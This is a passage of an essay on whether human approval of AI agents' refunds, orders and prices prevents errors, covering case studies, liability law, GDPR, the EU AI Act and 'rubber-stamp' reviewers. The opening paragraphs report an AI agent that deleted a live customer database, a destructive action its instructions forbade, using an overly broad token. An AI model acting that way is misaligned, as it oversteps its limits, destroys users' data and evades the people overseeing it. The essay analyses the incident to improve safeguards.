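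PocketOS's written instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested, but the agent took one anyway. An approval gate would have had to be in software that the agent couldn't bypass. Even then, a reviewer who thought the agent was working in the test environment might have approved the deletion, because the command identified the volume only by a long code. A request that read "live database, in use by customers" would have been much easier to reject.

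The 48-hour delay would have protected the data regardless of what the agent or the reviewer believed. A narrower token would also have helped. Crane had created this one to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He complains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab describes several narrower types but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise firms to distinguish what an agent can access from what it has authority to do. A refund agent has the same weakness if it has full access to the shop's payment account and its $50 limit appears only in its instructions.

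The table compares the four safeguards in these cases. Some entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Failure | Approval of each action | Fixed limit | Monitoring | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Impossible at that speed | Yes, if it could stop orders | Failed | No, other firms had already traded |
| Penny prices | Yes, but prices would have reacted more slowly | Yes, if enforced outside the program | Only with someone on duty that evening | Yes, until dispatch |
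| Deleted database | Only if the request identified the live data | Yes, through a narrower token | No, nine seconds is too short | Yes, with the 48-hour delay |

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

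Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Amazon did tighten its procedures in other ways. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that added "controlled friction" to changes in the most important retail systems. After an earlier interruption involving Kiro, its own coding agent, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems at AWS. Amazon's denial may be accurate if the new checks apply to all engineers working on critical systems, whether or not they use AI, but the public accounts don't make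 clear whether they do.

If Amazon's explanation is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that involved AI, because a person made the change. A senior engineer who reviewed all risky changes might have known that the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far one error could spread would have helped even if nobody noticed the error.

None of these accounts gives outage rates before and after the new procedures, so there is no good evidence that the procedures worked. A fall in outages wouldn't prove much on its own, because a week with four serious incidents is likely to be followed by a quieter one anyway, and engineers who need more time for each change will make fewer changes. Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes and account for the delay. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November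 2026 that new guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. The guidelines may change how engineers work, and they make the effect of the earlier review rules even harder to isolate.

### Why case reports can't give error rates

Case reports can show how a failure happened, but they are a poor guide to how often approval requirements fail or succeed. Suppose 900 shops let their agents pay refunds automatically and 100 require approval, and each shop has a 1% chance of a newsworthy disaster in a year. The press would report about nine disasters at the automated shops and about one at the shops that require approval. Readers might conclude that approval prevents most disasters, although in this example each shop's risk is the same with or without it.

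Successful reviews are missing too, which makes gates look less useful than they are. Nobody writes an article about a manager who stops a kettle from going on sale at $4. The losses that gates cause create the opposite bias, because each one is too small for anyone to report. In the refund example, a reviewer who wrongly blocks 1% of correct refunds costs a shop with 200 requests a day almost $29,000 a year.

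Knight would also have needed a second technician to check every installation, because it couldn't know which one would fail. The safeguard would therefore have cost more than it seems to in hindsight, when only one check appears necessary. It would still have been worthwhile at Knight, where a single loss of $460 million would pay for 460,000 checks at $1,000 each. A firm with less at stake would need to calculate whether the checks were worth their cost.

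Firms can also learn too little from their own mistakes. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when it mistakenly used test data to trade. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the problem that had just occurred.

### What the Air Canada ruling decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns a refund that Air Canada refused to pay. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, although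 an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

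The ruling has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and the tribunal's rulings on small claims don't bind courts. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence. The legal standard was reasonable care, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could make an argument that Air Canada could not. The ruling does not require a person to check a chatbot's answers.

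The Moffatt case also shows that having a person approve refunds may not catch a mistake the agent made earlier. Air Canada's employees reviewed Moffatt's claim and applied the airline's policy correctly when they refused it, but nobody had reviewed the earlier message that contained the mistake. A clerk who sees only the order and the policy will make the same decision, so the approval screen should show what the agent has already promised the customer.

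### Who pays when an agent pays or orders wrongly

When a shop's agent sends too much money, the shop will usually have to recover the money from the recipient or bear the loss. In the United States, state law governs payments between businesses and all wire transfers, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq. Under that law, if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. So if an agent uses the shop's valid credentials to wire $6,000 instead of $60, the bank will rarely have to repay the difference. The shop can usually demand the extra $5,940 back as a mistaken payment, but it may have to sue.

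Under the electronic-transactions law that nearly all US states have adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so a supplier can usually hold the shop to an order for 5,000 boxes of coffee filters. The main exception is an obvious mistake. Richard Lloyd of the consumer group Which? said of the penny prices that retailers don't usually have to honour a price that is clearly an error, and that some contracts begin only when the goods are dispatched.

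Deciding whether a mistake was obvious is harder when no person was paying attention. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated currency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer of the software that made the profitable trades had known or believed, since the software had no knowledge. The programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake, so the platform had no right to reverse the trades. A shop whose agent orders from another agent can't assume that a court will cancel an absurd deal.

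Customers now use agents too, which exposes the shop to mistakes it didn't make. The Mondaq article explains that a consumer who gives an agent their bank credentials generally remains responsible for its transfers, even when the agent goes beyond what they intended. Credit cards give the consumer more protection, because they can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss. A customer who just dislikes what their agent bought may also try to dispute the charge, so a shop has a reason to want the customer's own approval before it accepts a large order from an agent.

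An employee's approval changes little in a dispute with a bank, customer or supplier, because the shop is normally responsible for its employees' decisions too. The approval may even weaken the shop's position. If the shop's buyer approved the 5,000 boxes, the shop will find it harder to argue that the supplier should have spotted the mistake.

Approval matters more in a dispute between the shop and the company that sold it the agent. The Mondaq article says such cases depend on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A record of a clerk approving a $6,000 refund would probably help the seller, while a record of the agent paying $6,000 despite a $50 limit would help the shop. The contract could override either record, and a seller with more bargaining power will usually try to exclude its liability.

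Real oversight can still reduce a firm's legal risk. Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that a company's duties stay the same when it delegates work to AI, but that good controls can help it show responsible governance after something goes wrong. Regulators can also punish missing controls separately from the loss. Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). The rule it had broken requires brokers to prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, and having employees watch a screen did not satisfy it.

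### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The firm can comply by offering an appeal, without having a person approve each decision first.

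The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out token involvement.

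A $60 refund decision will seldom affect a customer significantly enough to fall under Article 22, though refusing money that someone is legally owed could arguably count as a legal effect. Closing a customer's account for suspected refund fraud is more likely to qualify. In both cases, the legal risk comes from decisions against the customer. If a shop has clerks approve payments but lets its agent refuse claims alone, the clerks' checks save money, but nobody reviews the refusals, where Article 22 might require a person. Letting customers appeal to a person would fix this and catch some of the wrongful refusals that an approval gate misses.

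Article 22 protects individuals, so an order from a corporate supplier falls outside it. An ordinary price change does too, because it isn't a decision about a particular person. A price based on someone's personal data could fall within it if it were high enough to stop them from buying in practice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Except for some biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each result, so monitoring with a stop button may be enough. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not shop refunds, reorders or ordinary pricing. According to The National Law Review's *EU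 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so having a clerk click through a queue of approvals may not change its legal status.

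American rules vary by state. California's privacy regulations give people rights over automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement exempts a decision from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, which the state later postponed, included an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Neither state's list of covered decisions includes ordinary shop refunds.

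Rules on pricing mostly require disclosure or protect competition. New York requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and EU law requires a similar notice. Since January 2026, California has specifically banned the use of shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The ban covers software that only recommends prices, so it applies even if a manager approves each price.

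| Rule | Refund | Reorder | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, for a serious refusal | No, if the supplier is a company | Rarely, and only for personalised prices |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No, except life and health insurance |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Possibly, for a serious refusal | No, if the supplier is a company | Rarely, and only for personalised prices |
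| California's rules on automated decisions | No | No | No, for ordinary goods |
| New York's pricing law | No | No | Disclosure if personalised |
| California's ban on collusion through shared algorithms | No | Possibly, if buyers use it to align terms | Yes, with or without approval |

For a typical shop, none of these rules requires a person to approve a refund, a reorder or a general price change before it takes effect.

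### The reviewer who takes the blame

Legal rewards for human involvement give firms a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the employee nearest to a failure absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The experiments with approval prompts suggest that a clerk who has to approve 300 refunds a day will miss errors. If one of those errors costs the shop $6,000, the record will include the clerk's name but may not include the eight seconds the manager allowed for each decision.

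Knight had a sign-off of this kind. In March 2012 its chief executive had to certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all nine people believed that the firm complied. Their signatures added no protection because the reviews behind them hadn't considered whether the order system could malfunction.

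*Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer shares this doubt and considers the approval model broken because "humans are not terribly consistent". This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits what researchers found in long sessions.

Courts and regulators can examine whether a human review was meaningful, even when someone has signed off the decision. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's human review of its decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. California's three conditions set a similar test. This scrutiny protects the person affected by the decision better than it protects the reviewer, because a court can reject a firm's defence without stopping the firm from dismissing the reviewer.

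Another reply is that the firm still pays, which is mostly right for legal liability to outsiders. The SEC penalised Knight, not the technician who missed a server, and the tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt. But the firm's liability doesn't protect an employee whose manager needs someone to blame.

Defenders of approval also argue that a named person will take more care than an anonymous process. That may be true of a buyer who spends an hour on a $20,000 order and can refuse it, but it is much less plausible for a clerk who is behind and whose manager complains about every delay. The experiments described earlier did not test whether personal responsibility makes reviewers catch more errors.

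Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has proposed that public agencies show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before citing that oversight to justify using it. Businesses could adopt the same standard. Before a shop makes a clerk answerable for refunds, it can plant incorrect refunds among the real ones and measure how many the clerk catches in the time available. If the clerk catches 14%, a manager who keeps the approval step knows that it lets most errors through and should take responsibility for the result.
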